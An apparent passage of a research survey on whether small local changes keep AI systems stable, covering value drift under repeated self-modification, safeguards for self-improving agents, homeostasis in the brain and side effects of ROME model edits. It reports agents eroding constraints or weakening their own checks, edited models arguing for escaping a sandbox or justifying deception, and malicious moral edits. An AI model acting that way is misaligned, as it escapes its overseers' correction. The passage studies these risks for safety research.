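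Suppose an agent thinks it could work faster if it were slightly less committed to some constraint. It is confident that it would still always obey the constraint at 95 per cent of its present commitment, so it accepts a cut of 5 per cent and no more. Its successor makes the same judgement about its own commitment and cuts another 5 per cent, which leaves 90.25 per cent of the original. The first version would have rejected a cut that large. After 14 such cuts, the commitment is at about 49 per cent of its original strength.

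Weakening a commitment may also make the agent more willing to weaken it further. If the agent accepts a 5 per cent cut, then a 6 per cent cut to what remains, then 7 per cent, and so on, the commitment falls below half its original strength after eight cuts.

The first agent may have been right that a 5 per cent cut was safe, but it was wrong about what its successor would do next. The post adds that banning changes to the same parameter twice in a row wouldn't solve the problem, because the second cut might come ten versions later. A floor at 95 per cent of the original commitment would solve it, provided that no later version could move the floor.

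A commenter replies that almost any AI would want to avoid value drift, so humans don't need to solve this problem in advance. A competent agent would foresee the whole series of cuts and refuse the first one, or make sure its successor couldn't continue. The realistic agent of Everitt and colleagues behaves this way. The commenter makes an exception for an AI that begins well below human intelligence and improves by modifying itself, and recommends avoiding that situation. Another commenter is less sure that drift is always a mistake, since an agent might reasonably revise one value to make it consistent with the others.

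The post's author accepts that an aligned agent would want to avoid drift, but doubts that it would always succeed. Even an agent of human intelligence might wrongly judge a small adjustment to be safe, especially since it must predict how a successor more intelligent than itself would reason. But the post is a thought experiment and gives no evidence that real agents reason this way. The fixed 5 per cent is only an illustration.

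### Everything the agent could become

Even if we know how large each modification can be, we know little about the range of agents that a series of modifications could produce. Wang, Dorchen and Jin's theorem in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* is about this range. At any time, an agent can choose from a family of predictors, and a self-modification may change that family. The reachable family is the union of all the families the agent could ever use under its own rule for accepting changes.

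The theorem measures a family's capacity by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its members can label in every possible way. Suppose a predictor sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes, according to whether a polynomial is positive or negative. Straight lines can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't label three points "yes, no, yes" because a line changes sign at most once. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. Polynomials of degree d can change sign up to d times, so their VC dimension is d + 1.

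The agent could now raise the degree by one whenever that improves its results on the data it has. Each change is as small as possible and may look beneficial. But with 20 data points, a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is no longer evidence about new cases. By the theorem, the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning from enough examples, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the VC dimension of the whole reachable family is finite. Without a cap on the degree, that dimension is infinite, so the agent loses the guarantee.

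Limiting the capacity of each version separately doesn't solve this either. A version that can apply only one fixed rule has a VC dimension of zero, the lowest possible. But if the agent can replace that rule with any other, the reachable family contains every rule, and its capacity is infinite.

The paper's proposed safeguard, the Two-Gate rule, accepts a modification only if it passes two checks:

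1. The error on held-out data (data not used for training) must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε is the most by which that data could misjudge any predictor's true error, and τ is the smallest improvement worth having.
2. The new family must lie inside a fixed reference family of limited capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the held-out data.

The factor of 2 allows for the old predictor looking worse than it is and the new one looking better. With ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.02, the measured error must fall by at least 0.04, for instance from 0.30 to 0.26. The true error then falls from at least 0.29 to at most 0.27, an improvement of at least 0.02. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best predictor in the reference family has an error of 0.10, the agent can therefore make at most ten modifications. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because ε comes from a statistical estimate.

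The second gate is a total limit on what the agent can become. It works only if the agent can't rewrite the gates, or if every change to them must preserve the same limit. Otherwise an agent that would gain from a larger family has a reason to weaken the limit. The paper acknowledges that this leads to a regress, in which each safeguard needs another to protect it, and doesn't claim to have solved it. The paper also assumes that all data are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but an agent that acts in the world can change the data it will see.

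The theorem is about learnability, not goals. An agent could completely reverse its behaviour without increasing its capacity. For example, a rule that answers "yes" to every positive number belongs to the same small family as one that answers "yes" to every negative number. The first gate would block such a reversal if it caused errors on the held-out data. But in a game like CoinRun, if the coin were at the right-hand end of every held-out level, both gates could admit an agent whose new goal was to go right rather than to get the coin.

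## How does the brain stay stable while its synapses keep changing?

The brain modifies itself constantly, mostly through local changes. Its nerve cells, or neurons, send brief electrical pulses that affect other neurons at junctions called synapses. Each synapse has a strength, like a weight in an artificial network. A pulse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire if the synapse is excitatory, and less likely if it is inhibitory. Experience can change a synapse within seconds or minutes, and the change may last a lifetime, yet neurons generally keep firing at workable rates. The best-known rule for learning at synapses is unstable, and the brain needs other mechanisms to counteract it, so the brain's stability does not show that local changes are safe in themselves.

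### Why Hebbian learning runs away

Hebbian plasticity, or learning by Hebb's rule, strengthens a synapse when the neurons at both ends are active together. This process reinforces itself, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron fire more, which strengthens the synapse further. Zenke and Gerstner (2017), in *Hebbian plasticity requires compensatory processes on multiple timescales*, compare this to the shriek of a loudspeaker when a microphone picks up its sound.

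Suppose a neuron has a single synapse of strength w, and its activity y is w times the input x. Hebb's rule, Δw = ηxy, then becomes Δw = ηx²w, which puts no limit on the synapse's growth. With x = 1 and η = 0.1, each step makes the synapse only 10 per cent stronger, but after 50 steps it has 117 times its original strength.

*Homeostatic role of heterosynaptic plasticity* (Chistiakova, Bannon and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated neuron with 100 synapses that learned by a rule of this type. Within 100 seconds every synapse had reached its maximum strength, and the neuron's firing rate had risen from 1.8 to 6.3 pulses a second. Under a version of the rule that favoured weakening, about 40 per cent of the synapses fell to zero strength, and the neuron was almost silent by the end, although its inputs were firing three times as often as at the start.

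Limiting how much each synapse can change isn't enough to keep a neuron's activity stable. Zenke and Gerstner point out that if every synapse must stay within 50 per cent of its initial strength, all of them can still strengthen by 50 per cent together, which would probably make the neuron pathologically active.

### How synaptic scaling works

In homeostatic plasticity, neurons adjust themselves to return their activity towards a set level. The best-studied form is synaptic scaling, in which a neuron strengthens or weakens its excitatory synapses together. Zenke and Gerstner describe a classic experiment on neurons growing in a dish, which normally fired about five times a second. A chemical change in the dish altered their firing rate, but it returned to normal over the next 24 hours.

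The traditional account has three steps:

1. The neuron senses its recent activity through the level of calcium in its cell body, because calcium enters when it fires.
2. Calcium-sensitive enzymes change the number of AMPA receptors at its synapses. These proteins detect glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signalling chemical. Too little firing leads to more receptors, and too much leads to fewer.
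3. Each incoming pulse now has a larger or smaller effect, so the firing rate moves back towards its set level.

Researchers test this by silencing neurons with tetrodotoxin (TTX), which stops them from firing, or overexciting them with bicuculline, which blocks inhibition. Chowdhury and Hell (2018) explain in *Homeostatic synaptic scaling* that long exposure to TTX strengthens synapses and long exposure to bicuculline weakens them. Researchers usually measure synaptic strength by the tiny current that flows into a neuron when a synapse spontaneously releases glutamate. In *Physiological APP processing is required for synaptic plasticity and cognition* (2026), two days of TTX raised the average current in normal mouse neurons from 32.5 to 47.0 picoamperes, or about 45 per cent.

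Scaling also happens in living animals. Chowdhury and Hell report that synapses in the visual cortex of rats scale up or down when the animals' visual experience changes. According to Yger and Gilson's *Models of Metaplasticity* (2015), scaling takes about a day in a dish, and two to three days in the visual cortex after an abrupt loss of input.

It is less clear what the neuron senses. *AMPA Receptor Trafficking in Homeostatic Synaptic Plasticity* describes an experiment in which Ibata and colleagues applied TTX only to the cell body of a single neuron. Within four hours, its calcium level had dropped, the enzyme CaMKIV had become less active, and its synapses had strengthened throughout the cell. This fits the traditional account. But *CaMKIV Signaling Is Not Essential for the Maintenance of Intrinsic or Synaptic Properties in Mouse Visual Cortex* (2021) found that living mice could maintain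 their synapses without CaMKIV signaling.

Gonzalez-Islas, Sabra and colleagues (2024), in *GABAergic synaptic scaling is triggered by changes in spiking activity*, raise a more basic doubt about whether excitatory scaling responds to firing rate. In an earlier experiment, the group blocked AMPA receptors while using light to keep the neurons firing at their normal rate. The excitatory synapses still scaled up, so the trigger seemed to be the loss of incoming signals, not a fall in firing. In the 2024 experiment, blocking the receptors roughly halved the strength of inhibitory synapses, but restoring the firing rate prevented this. They conclude that inhibitory scaling is the better candidate for regulating how much a neuron fires.

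### The same total, a different pattern

According to *An Improved Test for Detecting Multiplicative Homeostatic Synaptic Scaling* (Kim, Tsien and Alger, 2012), the relative strengths of synapses may store memories. It therefore matters that a neuron multiplies all its synaptic strengths by the same factor, because this would preserve their ratios.

Suppose a neuron has three equally active synapses with strengths of 1, 2 and 3, which sum to 6. Learning doubles the third, which raises the total to 9. Scaling then multiplies all three by 6/9 to bring the total back to 6.

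| Stage | First | Second | Third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| After learning | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| After scaling | 0.67 | 1.33 | 4 | 6 |
| After five such rounds | 0.06 | 0.12 | 5.82 | 6 |

Scaling restores the neuron's activity and keeps what it has learned. The second synapse is still twice as strong as the first, but the third is now three times as strong as the second, up from one and a half times. Repeated learning can increase that ratio much further. If one smell activates the first two synapses and another activates the third, the neuron at first responds equally to both, with a strength of 3. After five rounds of learning and scaling, it responds to the second smell 32 times as strongly as to the first, although its average response to the two is still 3.

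Chistiakova and colleagues describe the same effect in larger models that hold a neuron's total synaptic strength constant. Individual synapses still grow or shrink until some are near the maximum strength and the rest are near zero.

Scaling in real neurons may not be uniform. Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues ranked the currents in silenced and normal neurons by size, then divided each current from the silenced neurons by the normal current of the same rank. Uniform scaling would have given the same ratio throughout, but the ratio rose from about 1.2 for weak synapses to 1.5 for strong ones. If a synapse of strength 1 grows to 1.2 and one of strength 3 grows to 4.5, the stronger synapse goes from 3 times as strong as the weaker one to 3.75 times. Scaling would then change the stored pattern as well as the total strength.

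Other studies had similar results. In *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* (2022), strong synapses again scaled up more than weak ones after 48 hours of TTX. *Homeostatic Plasticity Studied Using In Vivo Hippocampal Activity-Blockade* (2007) found no common scaling factor after silencing neurons in living animals.

Other evidence supports uniform scaling. Kim and colleagues showed that the standard test can mislead because equipment misses the weakest currents, some of which become detectable after scaling up. When they corrected for this, a single factor of about 1.18 fitted their data. Venkatesan, Subramaniam and colleagues (2020), in *Differential Scaling of Synaptic Molecules within Functional Zones of an Excitatory Synapse*, found that several synaptic proteins scale by a common factor. *Synaptic up-scaling preserves motor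 circuit output after chronic, natural inactivity* (2017) found nearly proportional scaling in breathing-related neurons after a winter without use. Differences in the neurons' age and in how long they were silent may explain some of the disagreement between studies. But Gonzalez-Islas and colleagues attribute only the first 1 or 2 per cent of their data to missed currents, so at best scaling is uniform only in some cases.

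### Two other counterweights

Heterosynaptic plasticity changes synapses that were not active during learning. In one experiment that Chistiakova and colleagues describe, stimulating one set of inputs to neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, strengthened those inputs and weakened a different set. Unlike scaling, heterosynaptic plasticity can happen as fast as Hebbian learning, and the same bursts of strong activity trigger both.

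A classic model called Oja's rule adds such an effect to Hebb's:

Δw = η(xy − y²w)

The first part is Hebb's rule. The second part weakens every synapse whenever the neuron is active, including those with no input (x = 0). In the example with one synapse and x = 1, the activity y equals w, so the change is η(w − w³). A synapse with strength 0.5 grows and one with strength 2 shrinks, and both settle at 1. The second part stabilizes the synapse's strength, and the rule still uses only information available at the synapse.

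Metaplasticity instead changes the learning rule. A neuron's recent activity affects how easily its synapses will strengthen or weaken later. Yger and Gilson describe experiments on slices of hippocampus in which weak stimulation reduced the strengthening that a strong stimulus produced afterwards. The effect lasted more than an hour.

The Bienenstock–Cooper–Munro (BCM) rule models this with a sliding threshold θ:

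Δw = ηxy(y − θ)

Activity above a threshold strengthens a neuron's active synapses, and activity below it weakens them. The threshold follows the recent average of the square of the neuron's activity. If the activity has been steady at 1, the threshold is 1, and a burst at 2 strengthens the active synapses. If the activity has been at 2 for some time, the threshold has risen to 4, so the same level of activity weakens them.

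### The timescale paradox

Synaptic scaling takes hours or days, but Hebbian learning can change a synapse in seconds or minutes. If a neuron's firing rate doubled every ten minutes, it would reach 64 times its original rate in an hour, before scaling could do much to lower it.

In *Synaptic Plasticity in Neural Networks Needs Homeostasis with a Fast Rate Detector*, Zenke, Hennequin and Gerstner (2013) tested how quickly a stabilizing mechanism must respond by simulating a network of 25,000 neurons for up to 24 hours of biological time. Each neuron adjusted its learning rule using a running average of its own firing rate, much as in the BCM model. The network remained stable only if this average responded to changes within seconds to minutes. With a slower average, activity grew out of control in less than an hour. They found a similar requirement when they used synaptic scaling to stabilize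 the network.

Zenke and Gerstner describe the resulting paradox that real neurons are stable even though scaling, at the speed measured in experiments, is too slow to stabilise the models. They accept that the estimated critical time could be wrong by a factor of 5 or 10, because it depends on uncertain details of the neurons and network, but they think a factor of 100 is unlikely. They conclude that the brain must also have faster compensation, probably including heterosynaptic plasticity.

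A slow correction can also make a system swing back and forth. While activity is rising, the slow average lags behind it, so the correction is too weak. The average then stays high after activity has returned to its target, so the correction continues and activity falls too far. In the previous section's example of a steady push and a restoring pull, the agent settled at a shift of 1. If the pull depends instead on the shift 20 steps earlier, the shift climbs to about 2.5, drops to about −1.2 and then keeps swinging more widely.

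Yger and Gilson found such oscillations in several models of synaptic learning. In the BCM model, they appeared even when the threshold adjusted as quickly as the synapses. When the threshold took twice as long to adjust, the oscillations could drive synaptic strengths to zero, and the model no longer settled. Making a slow correction stronger increased the oscillations.

Speeding up homeostasis can stabilise a neuron's firing rate, but it can also suppress the neuron's signals and erase what it has learned. A neuron conveys information by firing above or below its average rate. Zenke and Gerstner consider a mechanism that returns the rate to a single set point within about two seconds. The neuron could still respond to a half-second stimulus, but the mechanism would suppress its response to anything that lasted more than five seconds. In their simulation, a fast sliding threshold stabilised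 the firing rate but left the stimulated synapses weaker than the unstimulated ones, which erased what the neuron had learned. When the threshold moved slowly, all the synapses reached their limits.

One proposed solution is to keep neural activity within a range instead of at a single set point. One fast process weakens synapses when activity is too high, another strengthens them when it is too low, and Hebbian learning operates freely in between. A neuron then has two stable states for a given stimulus, one with strong activity and one with weak activity, so a memory can survive whether the animal recalls it every other minute or once a year. Because the fast processes prevent runaway activity, slow homeostasis can make finer adjustments, such as reviving a neuron that never fires.

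Experiments have found fast heterosynaptic weakening, but the low-activity process in the model is hypothetical. Toyoizumi and colleagues, whose work Zenke and Gerstner discuss, propose instead that strengthening and weakening quickly reach their own limits, so scaling can act slowly.

*Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity* (Feighan, Thakare and colleagues, 2026) agrees that Hebbian learning needs homeostatic regulation, but shows that the two are hard to separate at a synapse. Both change the number of AMPA receptors, often by the same means. For example, Hebbian strengthening and scaling up both attach phosphate groups to stargazin, a protein that helps hold the receptors in place, and both kinds of weakening remove those groups. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (Kampa and Maffei, 2026) says it is still an open question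 how the various homeostatic mechanisms fit together in time, and whether they compete or cooperate.

### How far the analogy goes

Neuroscience supports the idea that local rules can keep a system stable when combined with a restoring pull that acts quickly enough. It doesn't support relying on small, local steps alone, since Hebbian learning takes such steps and becomes unstable on its own. The KL penalty on a language model acts quickly enough because training applies it to the current model at every update. If developers instead tested and corrected an agent once a year, the pull would be much slower.

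The more serious problem is that homeostatic plasticity regulates activity, not goals. Suppose the nightly assistant refuses 5 per cent of requests, and its developers correct it whenever that rate changes. The assistant could gradually start to refuse harmless requests and accept dangerous ones while still refusing exactly 5 per cent, and the developers would not correct it.

Animals, too, can acquire new preferences while homeostasis is working normally. Veneto, Kepçe and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-Type-Specific Synaptic Scaling Mechanisms Differentially Contribute to Associative Learning*, modelled experiments in which mice learned to associate a taste with an unpleasant experience. Four hours after training, the mice avoided both that taste and a new one. After 24 hours, they avoided only the original. When experimenters blocked excitatory scaling, the mice still avoided the new taste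 at 24 hours but not at 48. Scaling therefore helped make the learned aversion more precise, rather than returning the mice to their earlier preferences. These results concern behaviour towards tastes, so they are weak evidence about an animal's broader goals.

In the model, the set points also moved. After training, the neurons' activity settled below its original level. Without the mechanism that lowered them, the set points rose slightly, and the simulated memory never became specific to the original taste. A pull towards a movable set point doesn't limit the total change, just as a KL penalty doesn't if developers keep resetting the reference model.

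Zenke and Gerstner's model also gives each synapse its own reference strength, and strong activity in the neuron pulls the synapse back toward it. This protects the pattern of strengths as well as their total, which is closer to what a designer of stable agents would want. Similar ideas about synapses have inspired methods for reducing forgetting in artificial networks. But the reference strength can change over about 20 minutes or more, and the prediction that established synapses resist heterosynaptic changes still needs experimental testing. Even a fixed pattern of weights would preserve whatever goals the system had at the time, including bad ones.

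Homeostasis has a different meaning in AI safety. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, an online essay, proposes giving agents several bounded objectives, each with a target, much as an animal needs a limited amount of food and water. The agent loses points according to the square of its distance from each target. If it should make 100 paperclips, making 110 is as bad as making 90, and once it has made 100 and met its other targets, it can stop. The essay argues that such an agent would have less reason to take extreme actions or resist correction, but it reports no experiments.

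That proposal concerns which goals an agent should have, whereas homeostatic plasticity concerns how a system stays within working limits as it changes. Bounded goals can drift like any others. If each self-modification raised the paperclip target by one, 900 modifications would take it from 100 to 1,000, and the agent would still be homeostatic in the essay's sense at every stage. The essay says agents should accept new targets from people without resisting or causing the changes, but that the details still need working out.

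## What side effects do small edits to a language model have, singly and in sequence?

Model editing directly alters a few of a language model's weights to change a chosen fact or behaviour. One edit can be local in several senses: it can touch a single matrix, change it in the simplest possible pattern and target a single fact. Since 2022, researchers have been measuring what else such edits change, so editing is a good test of whether local changes have only local effects. Most of these measurements concern the model's abilities, and only a few concern the values it expresses.

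### How ROME rewrites one fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). Researchers usually test it on CounterFact, a collection of false statements. One test is to change a model's answer about what music Jon Larsen plays from jazz to opera.

Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward network, which applies two matrices in turn. ROME treats the second matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives a plain account of the procedure:

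1. Run the prompt and record the matrix's input at the last piece of the subject's name ("Larsen"). This list of numbers is the key, k. The matrix's output, Wk, is the current value.
2. Search for a new value, v\*, that would make the model answer "opera" if the matrix produced it. The search works like ordinary training, except that it adjusts v\* and leaves the weights alone.
3. Add a matrix Δ to W so that the key now produces the new value.

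Many matrices would satisfy the third step. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the layer's output for a large sample of other keys, K₀. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, write this as a minimisation problem, and for a single edit its solution is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here r = v\* − Wk is the correction to the value, and C = K₀K₀ᵀ measures how strongly the features of the sample keys occur, alone and together. Δ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, but it generally changes every entry of W, as a merged LoRA update does. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this rank-one pattern to identify the edited layer.

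The formula also predicts side effects. For any other key k′, the edit changes the matrix's output by

Δk′ = s × r, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Every other subject therefore receives the same correction, scaled by s. Suppose keys have just two features, a common one with a score of 100 in C and a rare one with a score of 1, and Larsen's key has both, so k = (1, 1). A subject with only the common feature gets about 1 per cent of the correction, but a subject with only the rare one gets 99 per cent. ROME's edit thus has little effect on what is typical of the sample, but spills over onto subjects that share the edited subject's unusual features.

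Engineers also have to choose which layer to edit. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, by default, based on experiments that trace where the model recalls facts. The original ROME paper found that edits worked best in the middle layers, as the tracing suggested. But the later paper found that tracing a particular fact to a layer does little to predict which layer is best to edit. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that an edit changes only the place where the fact is stored.

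### How researchers score an edit

Researchers evaluate edits with three standard scores. Success, or efficacy, measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt. Generalisation measures whether it also does so when the prompt is reworded. Locality measures whether its answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, for example whether it still says that other jazz musicians play jazz.

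Locality is the most important score here, and a method can do very badly on it while doing well on all the others. In the original ROME paper, ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-J the new fact every time, but the model then got nearly 90 per cent of prompts about neighbouring subjects wrong.

An edit can also get a perfect locality score and still badly damage the model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used ROME to make GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, name Microsoft instead of Apple as the maker of a product called Motion. The edit scored a perfect 1 for locality. But the model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 68 to 6,275, and its accuracy on a two-choice test of physical common sense fell from 71 to 55 per cent, close to guessing. A second edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location from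 Nashville to Toronto, scored 0 for locality but left perplexity and accuracy almost unchanged. The score comes from a small number of prompts that each need only a short completion, so it can understate or overstate the damage to the model.

Newer work checks for side effects more broadly. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) searches throughout the neighbourhood of a fact in the model's internal space, instead of testing a few written prompts. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on random text, and repeats its ability tests as 100 edits accumulate. These methods can catch more side effects, but researchers still have to decide in advance what to measure.

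### What ten edits did to Llama3-8B

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, tried to avoid that decision. They made ten successive ROME edits to Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The edits supplied details such as the city where Abel Seyler lived when he died (Tirana) and the university Gar Forman was connected with (Brown). The edits did well on the usual scores. Average success rose from 36 to 98 per cent, with the same result on reworded prompts, and locality was 80 per cent.

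The team then compared the free-form answers of the original and edited models on three sets of prompts. The first set asked whether the model would endorse statements expressing 135 personality traits, opinions and desires. The second, TruthfulQA, contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The third, BOLD, consists of opening words from Wikipedia sentences about people, professions and beliefs. For each group of related prompts, GPT-5 read 20 answers from each model and wrote a short description of how the two sets of answers differed, which the paper calls a hypothesis.

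A second language model tested each hypothesis by reading the description and a fresh answer, without knowing which model had written the answer, and scoring from 0 to 100 how well the answer matched the description of the original model. A hypothesis counted as validated if, after 200 judgements, the scores separated the two models better than chance. A correction for running many tests kept the expected share of false discoveries to 5 per cent. The procedure recovered the persona in every run when the team tried it on models with secretly assigned personas.

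They audited two other modified models in the same way. One was a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which is a broad change. The other was a Llama2-7B that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The table gives the average number of validated hypotheses over three runs.

| Change to the model | Persona prompts (of 135) | BOLD (of 50) | TruthfulQA (of 15) |
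|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten ROME edits | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

Forty-one validated differences is a lot from editing ten facts about obscure people and machines, especially as the edits moved the result of a conventional test on the same persona statements by only about 0.015 on average. That test compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's first word. The two findings are compatible because a model can agree with a statement as often as before and then go on to say something quite different.

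Much of the edited model's output was off topic. It kept bringing up Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about, and Pope and colleagues connect this with edits whose answers included Tirana. The original model described actors by their film roles, while the edited one often described them as exiles, political prisoners or human-rights campaigners. This difference was among the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.88. AUC is the probability that the judge correctly ranks a random answer from one model against a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is guessing. The edited model also tended to turn prompts into questionnaires with rating scales, perhaps because the edits were phrased as questions.

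The third pattern is the most relevant to goals. According to GPT-5's summary of the validated hypotheses, the edited model showed an "ethical drift", endorsing dominance more often and more readily justifying harm or deception. On prompts about escaping a sandbox (a restricted environment for testing software), it more often described confinement as imprisonment and argued for getting out.

The evidence for this pattern is much weaker than for the change of subject. The sandbox hypothesis had an AUC of 0.58, which fell to 0.49, no better than chance, on prompts about other topics. A hypothesis about treating deception as a means to good ends also scored 0.58. Style differences on the same persona prompts reached about 0.7.

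The descriptions also combine several differences. One says that the edited model mixes religion with self-help marketing, sometimes quotes hate speech and sometimes endorses global influence. A judge could recognise the edited model from the marketing alone, and the whole sentence would then count as validated. Pope and colleagues say that validation means a description helps to tell the models apart, not that every clause in it is true. Nobody tested the broader themes statistically, since GPT-5 wrote them from the list of hypotheses. The number of validated hypotheses also depends on the judge. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the main judge validated about 29 hypotheses for the edited model, while two alternatives validated 14 and 17.

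Some of the drift may come from a loss of coherence rather than a change in values. The same summary says that the edited model repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost track of the topic more often, and a less coherent model will sometimes endorse something unpleasant. Telling the two explanations apart would require prompts for which they predict different answers. It would also require testing other sets of ten edits, since all these results come from one set.

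The Harry Potter result makes the audit more credible because it shows that the procedure doesn't always report a difference. None of the 135 persona hypotheses passed, even though the team used 400 judgements for each, twice as many as for the edits, which should have made small differences easier to find. On BOLD, the audit did find that the model had become vaguer and left more blanks in answers unrelated to Harry Potter. So a narrow change can damage a neighbouring ability without changing expressed values in any way this audit could detect.

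### Edits aimed at moral judgements

Pope and colleagues edited facts and accidentally found a possible shift in values. Other researchers edit moral judgements directly. *CounterMoral* (2026) does this with ROME, which derives its key from the subject of the statement being edited. For moral judgements, *CounterMoral* derives the key from the last token of the phrase that describes the action.

In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,001 moral scenarios to test how far the effects of such an edit spread. In one scenario, a student can either share the credit for a group project or exaggerate their own part. The team edited either what the model would do in a scenario or how it judged an action. They then tested it on other scenarios and recorded its moral accuracy, meaning how often it gave the answer the dataset marks as right.

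A single edit could shift accuracy on moral questions well beyond the edited case. Edits towards good behaviour tended to raise accuracy elsewhere, and malicious edits tended to lower it. Accuracy changed most on questions about justice and virtue, and less on questions about duties. Methods that change weights, including ROME, generally had larger effects than putting the desired answer in the prompt.

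Malicious ROME edits to a Llama3 model barely changed its general ability. Average accuracy fell from 62.2 to 61.8 per cent on a set of true-or-false questions, and from 85.2 to 84.6 per cent on a test of logical inference. A developer who checked only those scores would have approved the edited model. The Motion and Microsoft case was the reverse, since the locality score was perfect but the model had lost its general ability.

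The edits probably changed something more general than the model's preference for one answer word, at least in the answers it gives. This makes the results better evidence about its values. Accuracy rose after benevolent edits, which a fixed preference for one word can't explain. Such a preference would lower accuracy towards 50 per cent on any two-choice test with equal numbers of each answer, and that would look like moral decline. The experiments were all in text and didn't test whether the model would act on this more general tendency in a long task.

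*Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that after edits to one layer of Llama-2 and Mistral models, harmful answers written as pseudocode (an informal outline of a program) became more common relative to harmful answers in ordinary text. Earlier work had found more harmful responses after model editing.

Small edits don't always change a model's values as intended. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) used editing to try to make a model evaluate work as a particular expert would. The edits produced some useful small shifts but often worked poorly when the expert's judgements were far from the model's own. The researchers conclude that this kind of judgement is often not localised or stable enough to edit in. That is mildly reassuring about deliberate attempts to install new values, but not about side effects, because if a disposition has no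 single location, restricting an edit to one place doesn't guarantee that the disposition will be unaffected.

### Why models collapsed under repeated edits

Studies of longer sequences of edits deal almost entirely with ability. They record whether the edits still hold, whether the model can do standard language tasks, and how large its weights have become. In the worst cases the model stops producing coherent text, which is a loss of ability rather than a change of goal.

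Early results showed that a single edit can make a language model collapse. Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit one CounterFact fact at a time, restoring the original model after each edit. All three models they tested collapsed after some of these single edits: 77 facts caused this in GPT-2-XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7b. The worst edit raised GPT-J's perplexity from 50 to over 184,000. The team then applied the 107 different facts that had caused these collapses to each model in sequence, using four editing methods. Nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits.

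With 107 ordinary facts, the damage to Llama2-7b depended on the editing method. A sequence of edits with ROME, which does not cap the change in the weights, left the model almost unharmed, with perplexity rising only from 37.3 to 37.5. With a fine-tuning method that does explicitly cap the change, the model's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 68 per cent to 0.02 per cent. Limiting the size of the change therefore did not protect the model in this experiment.

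The sudden failures were partly due to a coding problem. In GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, the facts whose edits caused them mostly had as their subject a single common word at the very start of the prompt. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced such collapses to irregularities in ROME's code. The denominator of the formula, kᵀC⁻¹k, should always be well above zero. But the code combined two versions of the key, one from the bare prompt and one averaged over prompts with extra text in front. When the subject is the first word, the two can differ greatly, because the subject has text before it only in the second version. The denominator can then be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update enormous.

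*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, reproduced the effect. In an edit that caused collapse, both the denominator and the size of the update were outside their normal ranges by a factor of about a thousand. Each of these edits was a rank-one change to a single matrix, so a rule that restricted only the place and pattern of a change would have allowed them. A limit on the size of each update would have stopped them.

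Correcting the code removed the sudden failures but not the slower decline. Another 2024 paper, *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, described models that gradually lost earlier edits and general ability before they failed outright. *KLOD* (2026) suggests a similar build-up in the outputs, where each edit may slightly shift probability among answers it wasn't meant to affect, and these shifts add up to a loss of locality after many edits.

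Ma and colleagues proposed an explanation for the decline and a remedy called PRUNE. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The largest divided by the smallest is the condition number, which limits how much the matrix can magnify a percentage error in its input. With singular values of 10 and 1, a 1 per cent error in the input can become a 10 per cent error in the output. If repeated edits raise the larger value to 1,000, the same input error can produce an output error ten times the size of the correct output. Ma and colleagues found that the condition number of an edited matrix grew as edits accumulated. PRUNE therefore shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated edits and leaves the rest unchanged.

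### Protecting the directions a model relies on

PRUNE limits how strongly edits stretch the matrix, without asking which directions the model needs most. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked at the directions themselves. Their starting point is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple mappings:

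W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term multiplies the input's component along vᵢ by the singular value σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. The terms with the largest singular values dominate.

Three experiments on a Llama3 model with 8 billion weights pointed to these terms. In the first, the team rebuilt the model's feed-forward matrices from only the terms with the largest singular values. The terms that made up the first 5 per cent of the sum of all singular values were enough to recover about 63 per cent of the model's original performance on language tasks.

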